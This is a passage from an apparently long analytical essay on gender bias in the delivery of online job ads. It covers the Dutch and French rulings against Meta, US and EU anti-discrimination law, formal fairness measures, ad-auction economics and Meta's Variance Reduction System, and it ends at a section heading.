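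Meta first disputed that the Netherlands had jurisdiction over it, but the Institute disagreed. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* explains that the Institute treated offering job ads on Facebook as a "service" under Dutch equal treatment law. Meta was therefore responsible as the provider of that service, even though it was neither the employer nor an employment agency. This interpretation avoids the gap that Datta and colleagues found in American law.

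Meta's other defense was that its algorithm showed people relevant ads. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the hearing in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview published by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026. According to Bannor, Meta said that its algorithm used many facts about a person, including age, interests, location and gender, to work out which ads to show. Bannor accepted that this can sound sensible, but a profile based on such facts doesn't show whether someone is suited or qualified for a particular job.

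The admission about gender hurt Meta's case. The ruling, as Dotto quotes it, found that Meta "has not refuted that this data point can promote stereotyping via the algorithm". MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* summarizes the Institute's concern that the algorithm, which learns from users' clicks, can build up a biased picture of them if nobody checks it. The Institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor how far its algorithm produced stereotypes and to take steps to neutralize them, but Meta had not shown that it did either.

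Showing people relevant ads could well be a legitimate aim. The justification failed because Meta couldn't show that it had controlled the side effects. Meta would also have struggled to argue that the gap was necessary, because it had already built a system to even out the delivery of job ads in the United States. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness told Dotto it was "outrageous" that Meta had not made the same changes everywhere.

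The Institute's decision is a little puzzling, because if an algorithm uses a person's gender to decide which job ads to show, that looks more like direct discrimination than a neutral rule with an unequal effect. Direct discrimination is generally much harder to justify under European law, so Meta might have been worse off if the Institute had classified the case that way. But gender was only one of many facts the algorithm used, and nobody outside Meta knew how much weight it carried.

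The claimants had also complained that Facebook showed job ads to some age groups more than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

The ruling is not legally binding, and the Institute can't fine Meta or force it to change its algorithm. But the experts Dotto interviewed said a court would have to consider the findings if someone sued. One of them, the Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker, said the ruling could also lead the Dutch data protection regulator to fine the company or order it to change particular algorithms.

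The duty to monitor may turn out to be the most useful part, because a company that has to measure its own gaps can't so easily say that it didn't know about them. In *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, Xenidis (2025) names poor testing and monitoring as a reason that algorithms discriminate without anyone noticing, and recommends checks before, during and after a system goes into use.

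### The French ruling and what followed

Like the Dutch Institute, France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads discriminates indirectly. It ruled on October 10, 2025 that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Global Witness brought the case with two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*.

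The French rights watchdog recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies take steps to make job ads non-discriminatory, and gave them three months to report back. Meta rejected the decision in early November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The deadline passed in January 2026. Anadolu Ajansı reviewed the French and Dutch cases that October and reported no lawsuit based on either ruling and no change to the algorithm in Europe.

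In Britain, Global Witness took its evidence to the equality and data protection regulators in 2021. Schona Jolly, the barrister who wrote its submission, thought the facts raised "a strong suspicion" that Facebook had broken the Equality Act. The three complaints relied on similar tests and very similar law. None had produced a binding order against Meta, so the practical difference between Europe and the United States is smaller than it appears from the rulings. American job seekers got a change to the delivery system through their government's settlement with Meta, while European job seekers got clearer statements that the old system was unlawful.

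### Courses, loans and women engineers

American and European lawmakers divided the territory differently, and the division doesn't always match what people lose when they miss an ad.

| Ad | Main US federal law on sex discrimination | Main EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Job vacancy | Title VII, for employers, unions and employment agencies | Directive 2006/54, on equal treatment at work |
| Apartment to rent | Fair Housing Act, for anyone who publishes the ad | Directive 2004/113, on goods and services |
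| Business loan | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for lenders | Directive 2004/113 |
| Private training course | Title IX, if the provider receives federal money | Directive 2006/54, if the course is vocational |
| Maternity clothes | None | Directive 2004/113, with its exception for goods meant for one sex |

Training courses show how arbitrary the American line can be. Suppose a union and a group of employers run an apprenticeship for electricians, and a private company sells a course that leads to the same work. Section 704(b) applies to the committee that runs the apprenticeship but probably not to the company, just as it didn't apply to the firm that sold executive coaching. Yet a woman who misses either ad loses much the same chance. Meta's settlement with the American government has the same limit, because the system it produced covers housing, jobs and credit but not education.

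European law handles this case better than a list of organizations does, because it follows the reason for caring about job ads more closely. Directive 2004/113 excludes education, but Directive 2006/54 covers vocational training because such training is a way into work. An electrician's course would therefore count as an opportunity, but an evening class in watercolors would not.

Loans are harder because some lenders want to favor the group that has had less access to credit. Brody cites a Carnegie Mellon study in which 58% of neutrally targeted credit ads went to a larger share of men than of women. A lender might try to correct this with an ad headed "Business Loans for Women", like one in the AdFisher experiment. Whether that is fair depends on the offer. If men can get the same loan on the same terms, the heading may put some of them off, but a man who applies will not lose out. If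 the loan is for women only, the lender is denying men something they could use, and it needs a better reason than the maternity shop does.

Under Directive 2004/113, promoting equality can be such a reason, and member states may also allow measures that make up for disadvantages linked to sex. The lender would still have to show that women in its market had trouble getting credit and that a women-only loan was a necessary response. American rules are stricter about the advertising. Facebook won't let a lender target any credit ad at women, even to reduce a gap that Facebook's own ad delivery may have helped create.

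A recruiter who wants more women engineers faces the same obstacle. Title VII protects men as well as women, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. An American ad that says "women engineers wanted" would therefore express an unlawful preference, and an ad shown only to women most likely would too.

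The recruiter can safely add people to the audience without removing anyone. If a general ad reaches 300 men and 200 women, the recruiter can also advertise through a society of women engineers and reach another 100 women, and no man loses the chance to see the job. The recruiter can also put women in the ad's pictures, but that may not achieve much. Brody mentions a construction workers' union that bought Facebook ads featuring women and didn't target either sex, but the audience was still two-thirds male.

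European law gives the recruiter more freedom, because member states may allow positive action for the sex that is underrepresented in an occupation. It may also give platforms more freedom to correct bias in their algorithms. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told the dating app Breeze that it could, and had to, adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. If the same reasoning applies to job ads, a platform that shows an engineering job to more women to undo its own bias is removing a disadvantage it created rather than giving women an advantage over men.

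## Equal by what measure

A platform that corrects its own bias by showing an engineering job ad to more women has to decide when to stop. It could aim to reach equal shares of all men and all women, or equal shares of the men and women who want that kind of work. When more men than women want it, the platform usually can't do both.

Suppose the audience for the job ad contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 300 of the men and 100 of the women are looking for engineering work. The ad reaches half of the job seekers of each sex and nobody else, so 150 men and 50 women see it.

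*Statistical parity* means that equal shares of men and women see an ad:

P(sees the ad | man) = P(sees the ad | woman)

P stands for probability, and the bar means "given that the person is". The left side is 15% and the right side is 5%, so the ad fails. *Conditional parity* means equal shares among men and women who are alike in some relevant trait, z:

P(sees the ad | man, z) = P(sees the ad | woman, z), for every value of z

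If z is whether a person is looking for engineering work, the ad passes, because it reaches 50% of both the men and the women who are looking, and no one else.

The platform could achieve statistical parity by also showing the ad to women who aren't looking for such work, or by moving impressions from men who are looking for it to women who are.

| Who sees the ad | Share of all men | Share of all women | Share of men looking | Share of women looking |
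|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 male and 50 female seekers | 15% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| The same people, plus 100 other women | 15% | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 male and 100 female seekers | 10% | 10% | 33% | 100% |

Both changes break conditional parity. In the second row, the ad reaches 11% of the women who aren't looking and none of the men who aren't looking. In the third row, a woman who is looking is three times as likely to see the ad as a man who is looking.

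No other plan would do better. Conditional parity requires the ad to reach the same share of seekers, s, in both sexes, and the same share of everyone else, n. It then reaches 0.3s + 0.7n of the men and 0.1s + 0.9n of the women. The difference is 0.2 × (s − n), which is zero only if s equals n. The firm can therefore satisfy both measures only by showing the ad to people who want the job at the same rate as to people who don't. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports similar conflicts in a simulated ad system, where enforcing one measure of fairness made the results worse by others.

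The second row of the table also shows how little statistical parity can achieve. The shares are equal, but no additional women who want the job have heard about it. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) warn that an advertiser could exploit this. An employer that didn't want to hire women could show its ad to the men most likely to apply and the women least likely to, and still report equal shares. It could even interview a few unqualified women and cite the results as a reason not to interview women in future.

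### Which trait counts

The same arithmetic applies to maternity clothes. Suppose 60 women and 4 men in the audience want to buy some, the men for their partners, and the ad reaches half of each group, or 3% of all the women and 0.2% of all the men. Statistical parity fails and conditional parity holds, just as with the engineering job. Hardly anyone would call the clothing ad unfair, even though women are 15 times as likely as men to see it, while men are only three times as likely as women to see the engineering ad.

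The two ads differ because advertisers and employers can't change who gets pregnant, but they may have influenced how many women look for engineering work.

Suppose 400 of the men and 200 of the women have engineering degrees, and everyone looking for engineering work is among them. Whether the job ad is shown fairly then depends on which men and women we compare.

| People compared | Men who see the ad | Women who see the ad |
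|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| People with engineering degrees | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| People looking for engineering work | 150 of 300 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Half of the women with degrees aren't looking for engineering work, compared with a quarter of the men. If these women have found careers they like better, the last row is the right comparison. If they gave up because employers kept rejecting them, using the last row would mean showing women fewer ads because of past discrimination, and the middle row is better. Someone who thinks schools put girls off engineering could object to the middle row as well.

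The choice of trait can reverse the verdict. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) recall in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* that the graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in 1973. But women had tended to apply to the most competitive departments, and a comparison within departments showed a small bias in their favor.

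As Ritov and colleagues point out, conditioning on a trait permits discrimination by it. If the trait is closely tied to sex, the test can't detect sex discrimination. An employer could hide a job ad from everyone who is pregnant and show it to half of everyone else. Among people who aren't pregnant, equal shares of men and women would see it, and there would be no pregnant men to compare with the pregnant women. The ad would pass, although everyone it excludes for being pregnant is a woman. Using pregnancy to decide who sees an ad is reasonable for maternity jeans but not for jobs.

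The platform's predicted click rate would be a poor choice of trait too. If rivals bid the same for everyone, men and women with the same predicted rate will see the ad equally often, so a platform that underrated women's interest would still pass the test. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a review of such measures, warns that decision-makers can game conditional parity in this way. It recommends leaving the choice of traits to legal or subject experts.

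The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke had to make this choice for its ads about starting a business. It wanted to reach men and women equally, in line with the state's population. Women own only 39% of American businesses. If the agency had used existing owners as its standard, it could have shown women 39% of the ads and called the result fair, which would have helped preserve the gap it was trying to close.

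Even an equal split between men and women leaves out people whose sex Google can't identify. Corpus and Koenecke note that these people may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, and they designed their campaign to include them.

### Treating similar people similarly

Statistical and conditional parity both compare averages, so an ad can satisfy either one while treating some individuals badly. Suppose the 50 women who see the job ad have no children, and the other 50 female job seekers are mothers who had no chance of seeing it. Conditional parity still holds, because half of the female job seekers see the ad, as before.

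*Individual fairness*, which Dwork and colleagues proposed, rules this out by comparing people in pairs. For a single ad, the condition is:

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y), for every two people x and y

Here p(x) is the probability that person x sees the ad. The distance d(x, y) is 0 if x and y are alike in everything that matters for this ad, and 1 if they are as different as possible. Equally qualified job seekers are at distance 0, so they must all have the same chance of seeing the ad. The engineering ad passes if the platform decides at random whether to show it to each seeker, with the same probability for all of them.

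The measure also protects people who are only partly similar. Suppose two people have engineering degrees but only one is looking, and the distance between them is 0.2. If seekers have a 50% chance of seeing the ad, graduates who aren't looking must have at least a 30% chance. With 100 such men and 100 such women, the ad would reach at least 180 men and 80 women on average, instead of 150 and 50.

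Dwork and colleagues also worked out the largest gender gap that individual fairness allows. If every woman is paired with a man so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, the largest gap is the average distance within pairs. Suppose seekers are at distance 1 from everyone else. The 100 female seekers pair with male seekers, and 700 of the other women pair with the 700 men who aren't looking. That leaves 200 women who aren't looking to pair with 200 men who are. The average distance is 0.2, so the gap can be as large as 20 percentage points, which happens if the ad reaches every seeker and no one else. If the distance were 0.5, the largest gap would be 10 points, the same as in the original example.

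Whoever sets the distances largely decides how much inequality to allow. Dwork and colleagues want the distances to be public and open to challenge, and suggest that a regulator impose them or a civil rights organization propose them. In one of their examples, a tracking company sorted web users into 66 groups, such as "White Picket Fences" for fairly young parents on middle incomes, and Capital One used the groups to decide which credit card to show each person. Under their proposal, the company would assign people to groups partly at random, so that similar people had similar chances of seeing each card. Capital One could still express its preferences within that limit.

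The distances can also allow for unequal opportunities. One argument for affirmative action is that a person's record may not show potential they never had the chance to develop. Dwork and colleagues suggest that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group could count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. For the engineering job, the 300 women with the most relevant backgrounds might count as similar to the 300 male seekers, so 150 of them would see the ad. Many would ignore it, because only 100 women are looking for such work, but others might consider the job for the first time.

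### What people would choose for themselves

Individual fairness can force the same treatment on people who want different things. In *Preference-Informed Fairness*, Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) imagine a university arranging job interviews for three equally qualified students, each of whom prefers a different employer. Individual fairness requires the university to give all three the same chance of meeting each employer, even though it could give every student their first choice.

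One alternative is *envy-freeness*, which means that nobody prefers another person's treatment to their own. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) recommends it partly because it doesn't require measuring how similar people are. But envy-freeness is too strict when people want the same thing. A student with much lower grades may envy the one who got the interview, even though the grades may be a good reason for the decision.

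Kim and colleagues combine the two ideas. Under their measure, a platform may treat person x differently from a similar person y if there is some alternative treatment, q, for which both of these are true:

D(q, treatment of y) ≤ d(x, y)

x likes their actual treatment at least as much as q

D measures how different two treatments are. The first line means that q would have satisfied individual fairness, and the second means that x loses nothing by not getting q. For example, a parent who is qualified for a technology job may prefer to see ads for toys. Individual fairness, applied to each ad separately, requires the platform to show the job ad equally often to the parent and to an equally qualified person without children. Under the combined measure, the platform can show the parent toy ads instead.

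This explains why men have no complaint about missing ads for maternity clothes, since most would rather see almost anything else. It also distinguishes between two women with engineering degrees who aren't looking for engineering work. One doesn't want to go back to it and loses nothing by missing a job ad. The other would be glad to hear of the job, and has a complaint if a similar man is more likely to see the ad. But a platform can't easily tell these women apart if it has never shown either of them such an ad. Kim and colleagues assume that the platform knows people's preferences, but acknowledge that it may estimate a minority's preferences less accurately.

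Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, apply a similar idea to whole groups. One of their tests accepts an unequal rule if no group gets less from it than from an equal one:

group's benefit under the unequal rule ≥ group's benefit under the equal rule

The result depends on which equal rule the ad is compared with. The engineering ad passes when compared with an ad that reaches 5% of each sex, because it reaches as many women and more men. It fails when compared with an ad that reaches 10% of each sex, because it reaches half as many women. Both versions in the second comparison reach 200 people, so the ad would fail for giving 50 of the women's places to men. Zafar and colleagues accept that equal shares are sometimes the better goal.

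Preferences can also be a poor guide to fairness. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites an argument that freedom from envy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. A woman who grew up believing that engineering was for men may not envy the men who see the job ad. A platform that respects her preference gives her what she wants but leaves the effects of her upbringing in place. Kim and colleagues concede that society may sometimes have to go against people's preferences to treat them as equals.

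### Advertisers who are fair alone and unfair together

Small differences in people's chances of seeing each ad can add up. Suppose ten high-paying and ten low-paying jobs compete for one ad slot. Bob has a 6% chance of seeing each high-paying job and a 4% chance of seeing each low-paying one, while Alice's chances are reversed. Both are certain to see a job ad, and their chances of seeing any particular one differ by only two percentage points. But Bob has a 60% chance of seeing a high-paying job, compared with 40% for Alice.

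*Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* proposes closing this loophole by applying the limit to every possible set of ads as well as to each ad alone. If Alice and Bob are at distance 0.02, their chances of seeing an ad for any high-paying job could then differ by at most two percentage points. The rule would also stop an employer from getting around the limit by splitting one ad into many.

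An auction can turn tiny differences in bids into large differences in who sees which ad, even when advertisers bid fairly. Suppose an employer bids $1.01 for Alice and $1.00 for Bob, while a shop bids $1.00 for Alice and $1.01 for Bob. Each advertiser bids almost the same amount for both people, but Alice sees only the job ad and Bob sees only the shop's ad. Because of cases like this, *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) concludes that standard auctions are incompatible with individual fairness.

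The gap can be much larger when advertisers have good reasons to value people differently, as in Dwork and Ilvento's case of the household goods seller that outbids an employer. If the seller bids for a person with probability p, and the employer with probability p′, the person sees the job ad with probability:

(1 − p) × p′

Suppose the employer bids half the time for each of two equally qualified women. The seller bids 80% of the time for one, a new mother, and 20% for the other. The seller may be acting fairly by its own standard, because new mothers buy more household goods. But the mother sees the job ad only 10% of the time, compared with 40% for the other woman.

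Dwork and Ilvento proved that this can happen with any two kinds of ad for which people can be partly similar, however the platform chooses between the ads. They also simulated 100 students who could each receive an invitation to a seminar or a free pizza lunch, but not both. When seminar invitations took priority, 23% of pairs of students had chances of getting pizza that differed by more than individual fairness allowed. The students' interests were random numbers, so this figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is in real advertising.

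An employer can raise its bid for all women and still miss new mothers, as Dwork and Ilvento warned. For example, 40 of 100 women looking for engineering work might be new mothers, for whom a seller of household goods bids $20 per thousand impressions. If the employer first bids $6 for everyone and then raises its bid for women to $9, the seller still outbids it for those 40.

| People looking for engineering work | Highest rival bid | Reached at $6 | Reached at $9 for women |
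|---|---|---|---|
| 300 men | $4 for 150, $8 for 150 | 150 (50%) | 150 (50%) |
| 60 women without a new baby | $4 for 30, $8 for 20, $12 for 10 | 30 (50%) | 50 (83%) |
| 40 new mothers | $20 for all | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 women | | 30 (30%) | 50 (50%) |

The ad now reaches half of the men and half of the women who are looking, so conditional parity holds. But it still reaches no new mothers, so other women are more likely to see it than men are. An auditor who compared only men and women would report that the employer had solved the problem.

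To reach the mothers, the employer would have to bid more than $20 for them, which requires knowing who they are. Employers often don't have that information, and the law may forbid them to collect it. Dwork and Ilvento conclude from cases like this that a rule that uses parental status may look discriminatory when an auditor examines it alone, but may be what makes the overall result fair.

The platform could fix this without knowing who is a parent. Dwork and Ilvento propose a method in which the platform first picks an advertiser at random, with the same odds for every user, and then checks whether that advertiser wants to reach this person. If the employer and the seller are each picked half the time, both women in the earlier example see the job ad 25% of the time. The drawback is that a slot stays empty when the chosen advertiser doesn't want to reach the person.

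*Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* relies on users' preferences instead. Each user lists the kinds of ad they care about, and the platform guarantees that they will see at least as many of those ads in total as anyone else does. A new mother who listed only jobs would have good protection, but if she listed both jobs and baby products, the platform could meet this guarantee by showing her only ads for baby products.

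### Whether people can make sense of what they see

An ad can reach equal shares of two groups and still be much more useful to one of them. Quaresmini and colleagues therefore propose a measure called *hermeneutical fairness*, which also considers whether people understand the ad. They build on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of *hermeneutical injustice*, which people suffer when they lack the shared concepts to make sense of something important in their lives. For example, a new mother who has never heard of postnatal depression may conclude that she is a bad parent.

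An ad campaign can supply such a concept, but Quaresmini and colleagues describe two ways it can go wrong. The campaign may never reach the people who need the concept, or it may repeatedly show them a misleading version of it. Their example of the second problem is ads about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which often list symptoms so broad that many viewers may wrongly think they have the disorder.

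The argument also applies to job ads. On the Chinese job board that removed its gender labels, women could already see the jobs meant for men, but many didn't apply until the labels were gone. If we measured only who saw the ads, we would have missed the problem.

Hermeneutical fairness has two conditions. One is statistical parity. The other uses ρ, the probability that a person would understand the ad:

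(sum of ρ over the men who see the ad) ÷ (sum of ρ over all men) = the same ratio for women

This means that the ad reaches equal shares of the men and women who would understand it. The formula is close to conditional parity, with understanding as the trait, and has the same weakness. Suppose an ad about pensions uses terms that every man has an 80% chance of understanding and every woman a 40% chance. It reaches 200 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. Both ratios are 20%, so the ad passes. But about 160 men and only 80 women understand it, which is the kind of inequality the proposal was supposed to detect.

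Quaresmini and colleagues also add a cost to the platform's calculations that does depend on how well people understand:

cost of showing the ad = ω × (1 − ρ) − θ × ρ

cost of not showing it = ξ

Here ω is the harm if the person misunderstands, θ is the benefit if they understand, and ξ is the harm of leaving them out. The platform multiplies this cost by a weight and subtracts the result from its expected earnings. In the simulations the weight is only 0.01. For one of the two groups, in three of the four scenarios, showing the ad to a typical member is worthwhile at a predicted click rate of 15% if the platform ignores understanding, and about 14% if it takes understanding into account. Someone who takes the argument seriously would presumably want understanding to make more difference than that.

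The evidence for the two harms is thin, and comes from surveys about AIDS advertising in 1986 and 1987, long before online ad auctions. Heterosexual respondents were less likely to report seeing a lot of the advertising. People who thought newspapers had been "too sensational" about AIDS also worried about it less, which might mean the coverage had put them off. But as Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge, people who weren't worried to begin with may have been quicker to call the coverage sensational.

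The proposal also suits some ads much better than others. An ad about a disease, a legal right or an unfamiliar career may help people understand their situation, but an ad for maternity jeans rarely does. Someone would have to decide which ads can help in this way and what counts as understanding them correctly, and a company selling a treatment might decide both in its own interest.

Platforms can't observe understanding, so they would have to infer it from what people click and read. Quaresmini and colleagues worry that this would encourage intrusive profiling and manipulation, and that a platform might favor whichever simple message sells best. They suggest it would be safer to collect evidence from volunteers, who would see different versions of an ad, explain it in their own words and apply it to a realistic situation. An employer could test a job ad this way before running it, to find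 out whether women read it as an invitation to apply.

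## What it costs to even out delivery, and who pays

An advertiser that wants its job ad to reach equal shares of men and women may have to outbid other companies for some of the women. In the example auction from the discussion of crowding out, a careers website bids $0.20 a click for everyone. It wins the auctions for 50% of men but only 40% of women, because retailers bid more for women. It pays an average of $0.10 a click for each group.

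To win half of the women too, the website has to bid 25 cents a click for them, which raises its average price for a woman's click to 12.5 cents. The additional clicks cost between 20 and 25 cents each, or 22.5 cents on average, because the website had already won the women for whom rivals bid less.

Suppose a million men and a million women each load one page. The website could equalize its delivery in three ways.

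| What the website does | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Total clicks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500,000 | 400,000 | 1,470 | $147.00 |
| Bids more for women | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,650 | $187.50 |
| Bids more for women and less for men, on the original budget | 443,000 | 443,000 | 1,461 | $147.00 |
| Bids less for men | 400,000 | 400,000 | 1,320 | $120.00 |

Bidding more for women costs the website $40.50 more and brings in 180 more clicks. If a click is worth the 20 cents that the website originally bid, those clicks are worth $36, so the website is only $4.50 worse off. If its budget is fixed, it loses just nine clicks, but men lose more impressions than women gain.

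The last row shows the cheapest way to equalize delivery, but it doesn't help any women. The website just stops showing the ad to 100,000 men. Philosophers and economists call this *leveling down*, and a rule that requires only equal shares allows it.

The cost rises quickly as the price gap widens. If the retailers' highest bids for women were twice as high, the website would start by winning only 20% of women. Raising that share to half would then leave it $81 worse off instead of $4.50.

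### Who pays when the website bids more

The website's higher bid also affects the retailers, even in auctions they still win, because the winner pays the second-highest bid. The size of the effect depends on how many retailers are competing. The next table compares a single shop with two shops that always bid the same amount, and shows what each party gains or loses when the website raises its bid for a million women.

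| | One shop competes | Two equally keen shops compete |
|---|---|---|
| Careers website | Loses $4.50 | Loses $4.50 |
| Shops | Lose $49.50 | No change |
| Platform | Gains $49.50 | No change |

With one shop, the website is always the runner-up, so its bid sets the price the shop pays. The shop loses 100,000 impressions and pays more for the rest, and the platform collects the extra money. With two equally keen shops, each already pushes the other's price up to the full value of the ad, so the website's higher bid doesn't change what they pay.

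A platform can therefore make money from a fairness measure. Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay also found, in a theoretical model, that some fairness policies raise a platform's revenue. In the worked auction, revenue rises only when the job advertiser's bid is high enough to set the price, the other bids are too low to have set it already, and the platform corrects the gap by raising bids for women. If the platform lowered bids for men instead, it would sell the website fewer impressions and could charge the other advertisers less.

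The case for charging the job advertiser is that it wants the workers and has legal duties toward applicants. But if evening out delivery makes job ads more expensive, some employers will buy fewer of them, and both men and women will miss openings. The retailers have done nothing wrong by bidding for customers, but they have no right to a particular ad slot at a particular price.

The platform is in the best position to pay. It could treat the website's bid for women as 25% higher when choosing the winner, but never charge the website more than its original bid. The website would then lose nothing. Even with two equally keen shops, the platform would lose only $4.50 of the $450 it earns from these million auctions. Meta warns that advertisers may move to a competitor without such safeguards. A rule that applied to every large platform would reduce that risk.

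Some existing rules make it harder to even out delivery. Google gives nonprofits free advertising but doesn't let them bid more than $2.00 a click. Corpus and Koenecke recommend removing this limit, because a charity that can't bid higher may miss the groups that cost more to reach, which often include women.

### Separate budgets for men and women

The simplest remedy is to run separate campaigns for men and women and adjust the budgets until the ad reaches equal shares of each. In the example auction, the website would have to spend 60% of its money on women. Facebook refused to let Lambrecht and Tucker run separate campaigns for a job-related ad, but Google allowed them for the state agency advertising help for people starting businesses.

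Corpus and Koenecke designed the agency's campaigns to include people whose sex Google can't identify, whom a campaign for men and another for women would miss. Google doesn't let advertisers target these people separately, but an advertiser can exclude one sex and so reach the other sex together with everyone whose sex is unknown. The researchers alternated between two pairs of campaigns for six weeks in January and February 2025:

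- one for women, and one for men and people of unknown sex
- one for men, and one for women and people of unknown sex

They switched between the pairs at different times and on different days so that the agency's campaigns would not bid against each other. They split the budget equally between the campaigns for men and those for women. They did this for both the agency's goals, clicks and site use, and compared the results with the original 2024 campaigns.

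| Whom each campaign targeted | Men's share of impressions when the goal was clicks | Men's share when the goal was use of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in 2024 | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| One sex and people of unknown sex | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One sex only | 52.2% | 52.6% |

When the goal was clicks, including people of unknown sex almost eliminated the benefit. The change from 55.0% to 54.7% is well within the margin of error. At the scale of the original campaign, that change would have meant about 400 more impressions to women, compared with more than 4,000 if each campaign had targeted only one sex. When the goal was use of the site, delivery was already close to equal, and targeting one sex at a time skewed it toward men.

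In the click campaigns that targeted only one sex, women cost about 10% more to reach than men, so the agency would have needed to spend about 52 cents of every dollar on women to reach as many women as men. Corpus and Koenecke recommend adjusting the budgets as prices change, which the agency could have done in a longer campaign.

Narrower targeting also raised the price of an impression. Campaigns aimed at one sex cost the most, and campaigns that also included people of unknown sex cost less, but still more than the original campaigns. Corpus and Koenecke call their design, which included people of unknown sex, a middle ground between cost and equality. That seems generous for the click campaigns, where the design raised the cost and barely changed who saw the ads. But it kept the ads available to people whom Google couldn't classify, which matters for a public service. The two sets of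 campaigns also ran at different times of year, and the researchers didn't assign people to them at random, so the comparison is imperfect.

### Bids that keep a running count

An advertiser can also equalize delivery within a single campaign by counting the men and women it has reached. Nasr and Tschantz worked out how an advertiser should bid if it commits to keeping the difference between the number of impressions shown to men and to women within a fixed limit.

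Their example advertiser values each impression at 20, while rivals bid 21 for women and 5 for men. Suppose the number of impressions it wins for men and for women can never differ by more than one, and a woman and then two men load the page. If it bids 20 each time, it loses the auction for the woman, earns 15 on the first man, and has to skip the second. If it bids 22 for the woman, it pays 21 and loses 1, but it can then win both men and earn 30. That leaves it with 29, only 1 less than it would have earned with no limit.

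Nasr and Tschantz proved that the best bid under such a limit is:

bid = value of this impression + δ × (future gains after winning − future gains after losing)

Here δ, a number slightly below 1, reflects the chance that the campaign will continue. For a woman, the second part is often positive, because winning her auction allows the advertiser to win more men later. For a man, it is often negative, so the advertiser bids less than the man's value and waits to win another at a lower price.

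They also designed a looser version based on the "four-fifths rule", which American regulators use to look for disparate impact in hiring. It requires the share of women reached to be at least four-fifths of the share of men. The careers website, which reaches 40% of women and 50% of men, would already pass, so complying would cost it nothing. The strictness of the rule can affect the cost more than the advertiser's skill at bidding does.

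In simulations, the cost to the advertiser varied but was manageable in the more realistic cases. It was highest when few women used the site, because rivals bought most of the available impressions and left the advertiser unable to bid for men. The platform's revenue usually stayed the same or rose, and in the worst case it fell by 0.7%. The revenue results came partly from 18 million real bids on Yahoo's search ads, dating from 2002 and 2003. The bids didn't show who would see each ad, so Nasr and Tschantz had to invent the difference between rivals' bids for men and for women.

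An advertiser can use this method without the platform changing its auction, but must know each viewer's sex before bidding. Few employers have that information or the software to use it. The platform has both, so it could offer the method as an option.

### How Meta's correction system works

Meta built the largest system of this kind, which it calls the Variance Reduction System, after the US government sued it over housing ads. The government alleged that Meta's algorithms used sex, race and other protected characteristics to decide who saw the ads. In a settlement that a court approved in June 2022, Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing ads and paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

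*Variance* here means the gap between the audience an ad could have had and the one it got. Meta and Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the system reduces it:

1. Meta finds the people in the advertiser's chosen audience who have seen any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days. It calculates the share of all those impressions that went to women, called the *eligible ratio*. Women who use the platforms a lot therefore count for more than women who rarely do.
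2. The ad starts running with no correction. After a set number of impressions, Meta counts how many went to men and how many to women. It adds random noise to the totals to make it harder to work out any one person's sex from them.
3. Meta compares the two shares. If women make up 50% of the eligible ratio but received 40% of the ad's impressions, the variance is 10%.
4. Each time the ad enters another auction, a model predicts whether showing it to this person would narrow the gap. The model doesn't receive the person's sex. It uses a summary of their past activity, such as the ads they have clicked.
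5. If the model predicts that the impression would help, Meta multiplies the advertiser's bid to make the ad more likely to win. Otherwise it can leave the bid alone or reduce it.
6. Meta counts again after the next batch of impressions and updates the correction.

With the correction, an ad's score becomes:

score = bid × predicted response rate × multiplier + ad quality

The same multiplier can correct a gap whatever its cause. In the opening example, the engineering firm would have won both women it lost with a multiplier of slightly more than 1.5, although it lost them for different reasons. Meta says it designed the system to ignore causes because they are so hard to separate.

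Timmaraju and colleagues set the upward bid multiplier high enough that it would have put a housing ad first in about 40% of past auctions, and the downward multiplier low enough that it would have put the ad last in about 85%. A separate model handles race, and each model outputs its own bid adjustment. If the outputs conflict, the system doesn't raise the bid.

Small campaigns are harder to correct. If Meta counts after every 15 impressions, an ad with 15,000 impressions gives the system 1,000 chances to adjust, but an ad with 150 gives it only ten. Counting more often would help, but would also make it easier to identify individuals.

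### The targets and Meta's results

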